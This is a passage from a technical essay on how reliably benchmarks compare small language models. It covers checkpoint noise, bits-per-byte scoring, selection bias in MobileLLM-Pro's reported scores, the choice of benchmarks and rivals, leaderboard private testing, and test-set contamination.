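Measuring noise across late checkpoints requires no extra training. To test whether this noise can be used to estimate variation between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty more one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisier between checkpoints also tended to be noisier between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order (an R² of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

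Although the two kinds of noise are correlated, they may differ in size. The researchers averaged the late checkpoints of each run before comparing runs, so the variation between runs is in addition to the variation between checkpoints. The number of checkpoints also affects how reliable a noise estimate is. In a test with OLMo 2 7B, an estimate of BoolQ's noise from 5 checkpoints came within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value only 16% of the time, compared with 88% for an estimate from 20.

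The table gives the ratio for nine of the benchmarks in Meta's table. The first column of numbers uses the open models near OLMo 2 1B, and the second uses one-billion-parameter models trained on the 25 DataDecide datasets. The last column shows how often results from 150-million-parameter models identified the better of two datasets.

| Benchmark | Ratio, open models | Ratio, 25 datasets | Correct decisions (%) |
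|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 11.8 | 74.3 |
| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 27.9 | 68.3 |
| PIQA | 14.2 | 4.2 | 73.3 |
| WinoGrande | 14.1 | 4.6 | 49.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| SIQA | 8.7 | 5.5 | 55.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| BoolQ | 4.9 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| OBQA | 4.8 | 2.1 | 65.7 |

The ratio depends on which models are compared. HellaSwag separates finished open models very well, but models that differ only in their training data score much closer together on it. ARC-Easy separates these models better than it separates finished open models, probably because the better-trained open models already get most of its questions right.

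Across benchmarks, the ratio for small models correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly. The ratio is a useful guide but leaves more than a third of the variation in decision accuracy unexplained. TriviaQA has the highest ratio in the middle column and still gave the right decision only 68% of the time. That column describes models with a billion parameters, and models a seventh of that size may answer too few trivia questions correctly to be ranked by them. The definition of signal may also contribute, because it uses only the highest and lowest scores, so one very poor dataset can raise the signal without making the others easier to tell apart.

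Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't necessarily make its scores more stable. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to generate a multiple-choice test of about 30,000 questions, and its scores varied more between checkpoints than scores on 300 ARC-Easy questions. Some benchmarks improved little beyond the first 1,000 questions. More questions reduce sampling error, but not the variation caused by a model's answers changing during training.

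### Attempts to improve the ratio

Heineman and colleagues tried three changes, one of which was to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full test and improved decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On their machine-written test, using the top six subjects improved decision accuracy by 5 points. They seem to have chosen the subjects and measured the gains on the same models, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

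They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which an earlier study found errors in at least 5% of questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

The researchers also averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. This raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% when they used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with one billion. The effect on individual benchmarks was small. Decision accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag and fell from 79.9% to 79.0% on SIQA. Averaging also helped the researchers predict the final ranking from runs stopped early.

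The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) ÷ bytes in the answer

Lower bits per byte is better. It changes with every small change in probability, whereas accuracy changes only when the correct answer becomes more or less probable than a wrong one. The next table shows the effect on the ratio for the 25 datasets and on decisions made with 150-million-parameter models.

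| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decisions, usual score (%) | Decisions, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 85.3 |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |

Decisions improved on 90% of the 30 benchmarks, but Heineman and colleagues' formula applies the same measure to the small and large models. The 95.3% for HellaSwag therefore appears to measure how often small models correctly predict which large model will have better bits per byte, not better accuracy.

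DataDecide sets a harder test because the small models' results must always predict accuracy at one billion parameters. Scoring the small models by the probability they gave the correct answer still helped. With 0.01% of the final computing budget, this measure gave decision accuracies above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks. On two mathematics benchmarks, it helped only when the researchers also used probability to judge the large models. As the small models approached the size of the large ones, ordinary accuracy became the better predictor.

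A probability measure can also improve even if the model can't tell which answer is correct. On BoolQ, this happens whenever the model puts more total probability on "yes" and "no" after a question. BoolQ's ratio rises from 1.5 to 64.8, yet decisions based on it are right only 62% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability of all the options predicted the better dataset about as well as the probability of the right one. They suggest that the total may reflect how much text from the benchmark's subject area the model was trained on.

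Ai2 used the same idea for Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. Its evaluation suite scores small models by the probability they assign to the correct answer when their accuracy is still at chance. This lets developers compare recipes on tasks such as coding long before a small model can solve any of the problems. The scores don't show how many problems the final model will solve.

### MobileLLM-Pro's merged and released checkpoints

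The two sets of base-model scores in the MobileLLM-Pro report differ by about as much as training noise can produce. One set, from an ablation table, is for the model merged from four specially trained copies, and the other is for the released model:

| Benchmark | Merged model, ablation table | Released model, main table | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Challenge | 54.16 | 52.62 | 1.54 |
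| ARC-Easy | 76.96 | 76.28 | 0.68 |
| BoolQ | 76.82 | 76.24 | 0.58 |
| HellaSwag | 67.58 | 67.11 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 40.18 | 39.85 | 0.33 |
| Average of ten, without the needle test | 56.73 | 56.17 | 0.56 |

Madaan and colleagues list 1,165 questions for ARC-Challenge, and Meta's scores are consistent with that number. Of these, the merged model answered 631 correctly and the released model 613. Sampling error can't explain the difference if both models were tested on the same questions.

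Huber and colleagues say they released the merged model. The same weights should get the same scores on the same test, apart from a few near-ties, so either the weights or the evaluation must have differed, and the report doesn't explain what differed.

The released model may differ from the one in the ablation table because the developers merged the four copies in unequal proportions, and other proportions would give a slightly different model. A 1.5-point gap on ARC-Challenge would be unremarkable between two nearby checkpoints. However, the released model is not ahead on any benchmark. If the developers tried several merges and put the one with the best scores in the ablation table, some of its advantage would be luck. A change in the prompts or numerical precision could also have lowered most of the released model's scores together.

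Chen and colleagues' re-test gave 52.5 on ARC-Challenge, close to the 52.62 in the main table, which suggests that 52.62 is the public file's score. Their settings may not match Meta's, so this doesn't rule out a difference in evaluation, but 52.62 is the safer figure to quote.

The choice hardly affects the comparison with Gemma, which is more than 14 points behind on ARC-Challenge either way. It matters more for the claim that merging beats the individual copies. In the ablation table, the merged model's average is 0.31 points above the best copy's 56.42, but the unexplained difference between the two tables is larger, at 0.56 points. The released model's average of 56.17 is below the best copy's.

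## The choice of rivals and benchmarks

By the time a laboratory writes its report, it often has more results than it will publish. It may have saved several checkpoints, run a benchmark both with and without solved examples, and tested more rivals than it plans to name. Its researchers then decide which models and benchmarks go into the table, how many solved examples to use, which checkpoint to release and which rows to average. Even if they act in good faith, these choices can favour their own model, because they have already seen the results.

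### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, whose scores differ only by chance and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer releases the one with the highest score. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single variant scores less than x standard deviations above the true level. The probability that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰, which equals one half at x = 1.50. So the chosen variant is as likely as not to look at least 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. On average it looks 1.54 better, and the excess grows slowly with the number of variants:

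| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best one |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |

σ depends on which score the developer uses for selection. Among the last checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, it was about 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.8 on BoolQ. If the checkpoints varied independently, taking the best of ten would add about 1.7 points to the ARC-Challenge score or 2.8 to the BoolQ score. An average over many benchmarks varies much less. Its standard deviation was 0.25 points across the three seeds of the 3-billion-parameter model in the last section, so picking the best of ten would add only 0.4.

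Huber and colleagues may have selected in this way when they chose the proportions for merging their four specialised copies. If so, luck probably added only a few tenths of a point to the average. Their main table gives the lower of the report's two sets of base-model scores.

The choice of benchmarks can affect a comparison far more than the choice of checkpoints, because two models can differ by 10 or 30 points on a single test for reasons other than chance.

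### Ten benchmarks or fourteen

When Chen and colleagues re-tested MobileLLM-Pro, they used ten of the benchmarks from the 2025 table and added four others: MMLU, DROP, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These are the averages for seven of the base models they tested:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Ten older benchmarks | Four added | All fourteen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
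| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 41.6 |
| MobileLLM-Pro | 1.1 | 56.3 | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | 49.8 | 24.1 | 42.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.5 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 48.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 56.7 | 35.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.9 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 53.3 |

MobileLLM-Pro leads OLMo 2 1B by 2.7 points on the set of ten benchmarks and trails it by 1.9 points on the set of fourteen. The same software produced every score, so the reversal comes entirely from which benchmarks were included.

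A single benchmark can change which model has the higher average. OLMo 2 averages higher than MobileLLM-Pro across all fourteen benchmarks, but only because of GSM8K, where it scores 38.6 and MobileLLM-Pro scores 6.6. Without GSM8K, MobileLLM-Pro is ahead by 0.4 points. Of the 1,001 ways to choose ten of the fourteen benchmarks, 182 give MobileLLM-Pro the higher average, and all but two of those leave out GSM8K.

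MobileLLM-Pro's average lead over OLMo 2 on the ten benchmarks depends heavily on BoolQ, where it is 14.6 points ahead. Without BoolQ, the lead falls from 2.7 points to 1.4. Each model wins seven of the fourteen rows. A table with only MobileLLM-Pro's seven wins would show it ahead by an average of 5.0 points, while a table with only OLMo 2's seven would show OLMo 2 ahead by 8.9.

The size of a model's lead also depends on how the tests are weighted. Chen and colleagues sort the fourteen tests into common sense, knowledge, science, reading and reasoning. Common sense has four tests and reasoning has two, so a plain average gives common sense twice the weight of reasoning. If the five groups count equally, OLMo 2's lead grows from 1.9 points to 2.8.

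Both lists are defensible. Small base models score well above the floor on most of the ten older benchmarks, while the four added tests have long ranked models of this size poorly. For example, Gemma, Llama and MobileLLM-Pro all score below 8% on GSM8K. But that reason for leaving GSM8K out is weakening. OLMo 2 1B, SmolLM2 1.7B and even the smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B score between 31% and 44%, so the test now separates small models clearly.

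Differences in GSM8K scores may mostly reflect differences in the models' training text. GSM8K comes with a training set, and Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand*, an essay by Lambert, points out that developers can easily use its prompts to raise their scores. Learning from problems written for the same test is different from learning arithmetic in general. A high score would still be useful to someone choosing a model for a mathematics tutor. The ten-benchmark average would be a better guide to finding a model that knows everyday facts, and the few rows closest to the intended use would be better still.

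The table also shows that the effect of changing the benchmarks depends on which rivals are chosen. MobileLLM-Pro has a higher average than Gemma and Llama on either list, so the 2025 report's claim about averages would still hold with the four extra tests included. Its claim that the model wins on every metric would not hold, because in the re-test both rivals beat MobileLLM-Pro on DROP, Gemma by 0.9 points and Llama by 5.4, and Llama is also slightly ahead on GSM8K.

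### The re-test had a model to present as well

Chen and colleagues chose the fourteen benchmarks for a paper that introduces their own MobileMoE models, so they had a stake in the results. These models use only some of their parameters for each token and therefore run faster. The longer list suits them. MobileMoE-S, the smallest, trails MobileLLM-Pro by 6.2 points on the ten older benchmarks but by only 0.4 on the fourteen.

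The choice of benchmarks affects one of the paper's main claims, that the 4-bit version of MobileMoE-S runs about two to four times as fast on phones as the 4-bit version of MobileLLM-Pro, with similar accuracy. The paper reports average accuracy of 44.0 for MobileMoE-S and 45.5 for MobileLLM-Pro. On the ten benchmarks from the earlier Meta paper, the same compressed models average 47.9 and 55.1, a gap of about 7 points that most people would not consider similar accuracy.

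The two compressed models also differ in that MobileMoE-S is instruction-tuned, while MobileLLM-Pro is a base model. Chen and colleagues disclose this difference, which probably helps their model on GSM8K, where it scores 40.8 and MobileLLM-Pro scores 4.1. Instruction tuning raised the uncompressed MobileMoE-S's score on that test from 36.2 to 52.2.

None of this makes the re-test scores wrong. MMLU and GSM8K are among the most widely reported benchmarks, and the paper prints every row, so a reader can recompute the averages. But the people who ran the re-test have an interest in the result, so a reader should treat their fourteen-benchmark average as another author's choice, not as the correction of a biased one.

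### Rivals missing from the 2025 table

The introduction to the MobileLLM-Pro report names Qwen3 and SmolLM2 as examples of compact models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The results table omits both, along with OLMo 2 1B, and compares MobileLLM-Pro only with Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Judging by the re-test, MobileLLM-Pro would still have had the best average on the ten benchmarks if the comparison had included OLMo 2. But OLMo 2 scores higher on HellaSwag, TriviaQA and WinoGrande, so Huber and colleagues could not have claimed a win on every metric. SmolLM2 1.7B would have had a higher average than MobileLLM-Pro, by 0.4 points. The re-test uses the newer Qwen3.5 models instead of Qwen3, so it can't show how Qwen3 would have done in 2025.

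Size is a fair reason for some of these omissions. SmolLM2 1.7B has over 50% more parameters than MobileLLM-Pro. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take about 0.85 gigabytes, compared with 0.55 for MobileLLM-Pro, so a developer who needs to fit a model into a phone's memory may not be able to use it. The omission of OLMo 2 1B is harder to judge, because the model has "1B" in its name but is nearly 40% larger than MobileLLM-Pro. In *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*, Lambert describes the base model's scores as largely "mid" and explains that Ai2, its developer, released it late because the team didn't know whether it was good enough.

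Parameter counts aren't fully comparable either, because each total includes the embedding table. Without it, MobileLLM-Pro has about 825 million parameters and Gemma 3 1B has 698 million, which widens the difference from 8% to 18%.

The differences in training are larger. The last column below shows parameters multiplied by training tokens, scaled so that MobileLLM-Pro equals 1. This product is roughly proportional to the computing needed to train the model itself.

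| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Distilled from a larger model | Relative computing, without teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| MobileLLM-Pro | 1.08 | 1.4 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 2 | Yes | 1.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.5 | 4 | No | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | 9 | Yes | 7.1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 11 | No | 12.3 |

MobileLLM-Pro used remarkably little computing for its scores by this measure, which leaves out the teacher, the larger model used for distillation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes about two. MobileLLM-Pro's teacher, Llama 4 Scout, uses 17 billion parameters per token, so running it over all the training text takes about five times as much computing as training the small model. Counting this run, MobileLLM-Pro needed roughly 1.6 times as much computing as OLMo 2 1B, instead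 of a quarter as much, and that still excludes the computing used to train Scout.

The right figure depends on the reader's position, though someone choosing a model to download can ignore the question. Meta already had Scout and could treat its training as paid for. A university group with no large model would care more about how well a recipe works without one. In the ablation by Huber and colleagues, distillation added 4.4 points, which is more than MobileLLM-Pro's lead over OLMo 2 on the ten benchmarks.

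### Evidence of selective reporting

The best evidence that developers report selectively comes from Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chat models. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

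Singh and colleagues found that the organisers of Chatbot Arena let a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest rating would have been too high by about two standard deviations of the measurement error. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage would normally be genuine. Singh and colleagues used simulations and their own private entries to show that choosing the best of several versions raises a provider's rating.

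Many of these researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that users were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They report that Cohere had tested no private versions before the study. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't undermine the count of private versions. They recommend that the organisers publish every submitted model's score permanently and limit how many versions a provider can test at once, for example to three.

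The study shows that large laboratories tested many versions where the rules let them withhold the weaker results. It can't show how often this happens with base-model tables, because laboratories run those tests on their own computers and leave no public record. Lambert, who builds models at Ai2, writes in his essay that laboratories keep some benchmarks aside as a true test but "no one discloses which ones they choose". He also passes on rumours that some use custom prompts for important benchmarks such as GSM8K. Measuring how common selective reporting is would require the scores that laboratories computed but didn't publish.

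The MobileLLM-Pro paper cites other compact models but compares its own with only two. It would be speculation to say that others were tested and dropped because of their results, and the paper's table for instruction-tuned models is evidence against it. In that table, MobileLLM-Pro scores 4.5 points below Llama on MMLU and 18 points below Gemma on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

### Designs that limit the choice

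Developers have less room to choose their benchmarks when they adopt a standard set by someone else. Gu and colleagues built their ten-task standard from benchmarks already common on Hugging Face's leaderboard, in the Llama papers and in HELM. A developer who adopts the whole standard can't leave out a poor result without readers noticing.

Developers can still adjust their training to raise scores on a fixed list of benchmarks. Ai2 therefore doesn't run its own model on some benchmarks until the design is final. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that improvements on the benchmarks used during development mostly carried over to these held-out ones. It also notes that nobody can guarantee the held-out benchmarks were new to the other models, and asks developers to state which tasks they monitor during training.

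The more rivals a paper includes, the harder it is to choose only weak ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares Ai2's 7-billion-parameter base model with eleven others, and Ai2's model loses many of the comparisons. Qwen3 8B, for example, scores 12.5 points higher in mathematics and 15.4 points higher in coding. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists each model's size and training tokens above the scores, so readers can see that Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on six times as much text as Ai2 used for its own model.

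The same table also compares two much more closely matched models, Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, which both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 6 trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid, the newer architecture, scores higher on all five groups of tasks, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. Olmo 3's scores on these groups differ by at most 0.2 points between the two reports, far less than the scores differ between Meta's two papers.

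Ai2 combined several of these methods when it released Olmicro, five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* compares them with 37 other open base models on OlmoBaseEval, a suite Ai2 had introduced a year earlier with Olmo 3. The largest Olmicro model, trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, averages 56.5, almost the same as the 56.7 of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on 11.2 trillion. A Korean summary of the technical report, *Olmicro* (2026), gives the two averages as 56.6 and 56.9 and adds that the Olmicro model does worse than Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B in mathematics and coding.

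Ai2 also compared models by estimated training compute, and only Falcon-H1 scored higher with a similar amount. This is much better evidence about a training recipe than a comparison of models with the same nominal size. Because the Olmicro models share a recipe, the smaller ones can also be used to check the largest one's score. A trend line through the four smaller models predicts the largest one's average to within 0.3 points, which would be unlikely if that score were mainly a lucky pick.

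Ai2 still chose the tasks, the 37 models to include, and which of them to name in the announcement. It also built the suite and had a year to learn what raises the scores. Two of the five groups of tasks are mathematics and coding, which make up 40% of the average if the groups count equally. Meta's 2025 table for base models has no row for either.

The comparison by training compute leaves out distilled models and those without published token counts. Both exclusions are reasonable because a teacher model's compute is hard to estimate, and without a token count any estimate is a guess. But they remove all three models in Meta's table (MobileLLM-Pro, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B), so the finding that only Falcon-H1 did better doesn't cover them. Ai2 has published its evaluation results along with the models, so anyone who wants to weight the benchmarks differently or choose other rivals can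 calculate a different average.

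## Whether a lead on these tests predicts anything else

MobileLLM-Pro leads Llama 3.2 1B by about 14 points on BoolQ in both of Meta's papers, so neither luck with the questions nor the details of one test setup explains the gap. But nearly everyone who downloads a model wants it to read, recall and reason well on other text, usually after tuning. A repeatable lead may not carry over to that text if the model's training data included the test questions, or included far more examples of that kind of task than its rivals' data did.

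### Leaked test questions

HellaSwag, BoolQ, TriviaQA and ARC have been public since 2019 or earlier, so a web crawl may pick up copies of their questions from code repositories or tutorials. HellaSwag can leak even if nobody copies it, because a crawl that includes WikiHow may contain the original passages with their correct endings.

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training text for runs of words that also occur in a test question. OpenAI used this method to sort GPT-3's test questions into "clean" and "dirty". Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report that overlap might have added up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024). Such estimates are rough, because the dirty questions may be easier for other reasons and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases.

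More thorough checks for overlap are possible on small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K problems, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Huber and colleagues describe no check for overlap in MobileLLM-Pro's main training data, which has about 1.5 billion documents, but they name the public datasets they used, so outsiders could run a search.

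Finding a copy of a question doesn't show how much it raised the score. To measure that, Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch and planted the leaks themselves. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Easy, and inserted them with their answers at random points in the training text. They kept 10,000 other questions out of training for comparison. All the models in this experiment had about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by a well-known 2022 study called Chinchilla. These are their accuracies in percent:

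| Copies of each question in the training text | 124M model | 1.6B model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 42.2 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 67.6 |
| 12 | 56.9 | 82.3 |
| 144 | 96.5 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the larger model's score by more than 15 points, an increase larger than almost any gap in Meta's table. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as 3 points at this ratio.

Models trained for longer forget much of what they learn from leaked questions. With twice the Chinchilla amount of text, 12 copies of the questions raised the 124-million-parameter model's accuracy by 18 points. With 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. In another test, they inserted the questions only early in training, and even 144 copies had no measurable effect after a further five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. They also gave a partly trained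 OLMo 7B four copies. It gained 17 points on average, then lost 87% of that gain during 13% of its remaining training. OLMo 1B forgot along nearly the same curve, but in fewer steps. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found, in a second experiment with the same seven benchmarks, that models can forget leaked questions.

MobileLLM-Pro was trained on 1,300 tokens per parameter, about 65 times the Chinchilla amount. Its developers made roughly one pass over their main web dataset, so a test question on a single page would have appeared about once in training. A few stray copies early in the run probably had little effect. Copies on many pages would be more worrying, because Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect when repetitions were spread throughout training. Copies near the end would also leave little time for forgetting.

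### Practice at the task

A developer can raise a benchmark score without using any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and say it isn't cheating. Some developers add instruction data to pre-training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote part of their text to resemble question answering, which may explain why that model could already answer ARC questions by letter when Falcon 7B couldn't. Others choose their data by training trial models and comparing their benchmark scores.

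*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a very direct way to match training data to benchmarks. The researchers score a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, train a fast classifier to predict those scores, and keep the top-scoring 10% of the text. Huber and colleagues used a milder method, weighting their data sources by "predicted downstream utility", but they don't specify which tasks they used to measure it.

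Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computing, so they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing used for pre-training, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise and *r* is the score from random guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal computing.

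They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and fitted the equation again. For the multiple-choice tests, this data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks' training sets, or 30 million tokens. The table gives θ in points:

| Test | Advantage of newer models | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU, with letters | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, with letters | 12.0 | 1.4 |
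| HellaSwag, with letters | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant. The researchers also reproduced the effect by training only some of the older models on the practice data. Those models scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared once the others were trained on the same data.

The newer models had no significant advantage on ARC or HellaSwag when the questions were in the usual cloze form. They had an advantage only when the same questions came with lettered options, which suggests practice with the format. If they had memorised the questions, they would probably have had some advantage in the cloze form too. This result is fairly reassuring for the ARC and HellaSwag rows in Meta's table, which are almost certainly cloze scores. It is less reassuring for BoolQ, where a model has to learn to express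 its answer as "yes" or "no", and for the two tests with written answers.

As a correction, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific fine-tuning before comparing scores. For BoolQ, this would mean fine-tuning MobileLLM-Pro, Gemma and Llama on the benchmark's training questions and then testing all three. There is reason to expect a much smaller gap, since such training brought even BERT-Large to about the score that MobileLLM-Pro has as released.

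With the correction, the comparison shows which model is the better starting point for further training. That may not be the better model to use as it comes, since the user then benefits from any relevant training it has already had. A small average gap between older and newer models also doesn't mean that any two particular models are equal.

### MobileLLM-Pro's last 500 steps

Near the end of pre-training, Huber and colleagues merged four specialised copies that had each trained for only 500 steps. Together the copies used 240 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the amount in the main phase. The last column of this table shows Gemma 3 1B's scores from Meta's 2025 comparison.

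| Benchmark | Before | Merged | Gain | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy | 71.37 | 76.96 | 5.59 | 73.00 |
| BoolQ | 71.28 | 76.82 | 5.54 | 63.20 |
| Natural Questions | 12.02 | 16.29 | 4.27 | 9.48 |
| SIQA | 47.29 | 51.23 | 3.94 | 48.90 |
| TriviaQA | 36.61 | 40.18 | 3.57 | 39.80 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.64 | 54.16 | 3.52 | 38.40 |
| HellaSwag | 65.77 | 67.58 | 1.81 | 62.30 |
| PIQA | 75.57 | 76.55 | 0.98 | 73.80 |
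| WinoGrande | 63.30 | 63.54 | 0.24 | 58.20 |

Before this stage, the model trailed Gemma on ARC-Easy, SIQA and TriviaQA, so Huber and colleagues could not have claimed to beat Gemma on every row without the last 500 steps. The model's average lead over the nine rows was 3.0 points before the stage, and merging raised it to 6.2 (5.7 for the released version).

Nothing in the report suggests that the specialist data contained test questions, and more ordinary explanations fit the pattern of results. Huber and colleagues describe the data as high-quality text grouped by domain, and mention reasoning, factuality and question answering as examples. The biggest gains are on tests that ask a direct question. All four copies gained 2 to 7 points on BoolQ and ARC-Easy, and all four slipped slightly on WinoGrande, where the model only compares two versions of a sentence.

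The mid-training of Meta's later MobileMoE models shows a similar pattern at a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues trained the three models on about 500 billion more tokens, with more mathematics, code and question-answering data and less ordinary web text. The models' ARC-Easy scores rose by 4.5 to 6.4 points, while their WinoGrande scores changed by between −1.7 and +0.9 points.

Some of MobileLLM-Pro's gain probably comes from better use of knowledge the model already had, but it's hard to say how much. Huber and colleagues don't report results for a fifth copy trained for 500 steps on the ordinary mixture, which would have helped to separate the effect of the specialist data from that of extra training.

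### The lead after instruction tuning

If a higher base score meant a better foundation, one would expect it to show after tuning as well. In Chen and colleagues' re-test, MobileLLM-Pro's lead over Llama didn't survive. These are the averages over their fourteen benchmarks:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileLLM-Pro | 47.0 | 40.0 | −7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5 | 46.9 | +4.4 |
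| Gemma 3 1B | 41.6 | 44.0 | +2.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.9 | 49.0 | +0.1 |

The tuned Llama beats the tuned MobileLLM-Pro on all fourteen tests except DROP. The base MobileLLM-Pro was far ahead on BoolQ, but the tuned version scores 68.8, behind the tuned Gemma at 75.8 and the tuned Llama at 71.6. This fits the idea that the base Gemma and Llama could already interpret the passages but hadn't learned the format.

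In Meta's own 2025 report, the tuned MobileLLM-Pro looks much better, beating Llama on seven of nine benchmarks, tying on one and losing only on MMLU. In a small trial with 100 prompts per task, it won 42 to 30 on summarization, 53 to 30 on rewriting, 56 to 8 on recall and 40 to 35 on tool calling. Excluding ties, only the rewriting and recall margins are too large to attribute to chance.

The tuning recipe could explain part of MobileLLM-Pro's drop in the re-test. Huber and colleagues write that in a final stage, which used synthetic data, they gave up some benchmark performance to make the model safer and better at identifying itself correctly. They don't report how many points the model lost. Each company also tuned its own model with its own data, so the tuned scores reflect the recipe as well as the base model.

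Prompt format seems at least as important. Huber and colleagues presented every test as a conversation, while Chen and colleagues list no chat template for their fourteen benchmarks. The re-test did use chat prompts for some other tests, including the first three in this table:

| Benchmark | MobileLLM-Pro, 2025 | 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | 59.8 | 59.8 | 37.8 | 36.6 |
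| MBPP | 46.8 | 44.2 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| IFEval | 62.0 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 58.7 |
| MMLU | 44.8 | 38.7 | 49.3 | 46.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62.7 | 35.8 | 59.4 | 42.1 |
| HellaSwag | 58.4 | 52.2 | 41.2 | 61.7 |

The two papers report nearly the same scores on the tests that both ran in a conversation format, and MobileLLM-Pro wins each time. Their scores differ much more when the format changes, and the winner changes on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Without a chat template, the tuned MobileLLM-Pro gets 51.7% on WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50%, although its base version gets 63.2%. It seems more likely that the tuned model performs badly with plain-text prompts than that tuning removed nearly all of its ability to do the task.

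Format can't explain the whole deficit, though, because Llama was tested on the same plain-text prompts and still scored well. Llama also leads by 27.8 to 17.0 on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K that Chen and colleagues ran with a chat template. The tuned MobileLLM-Pro is probably better than Llama at short coding tasks and worse at arithmetic, and the base table includes no test of either skill. Testing both tuned models on all fourteen benchmarks with and without the template would show how much of the 6.9-point deficit comes from the prompts.

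### Evidence that base scores do predict something

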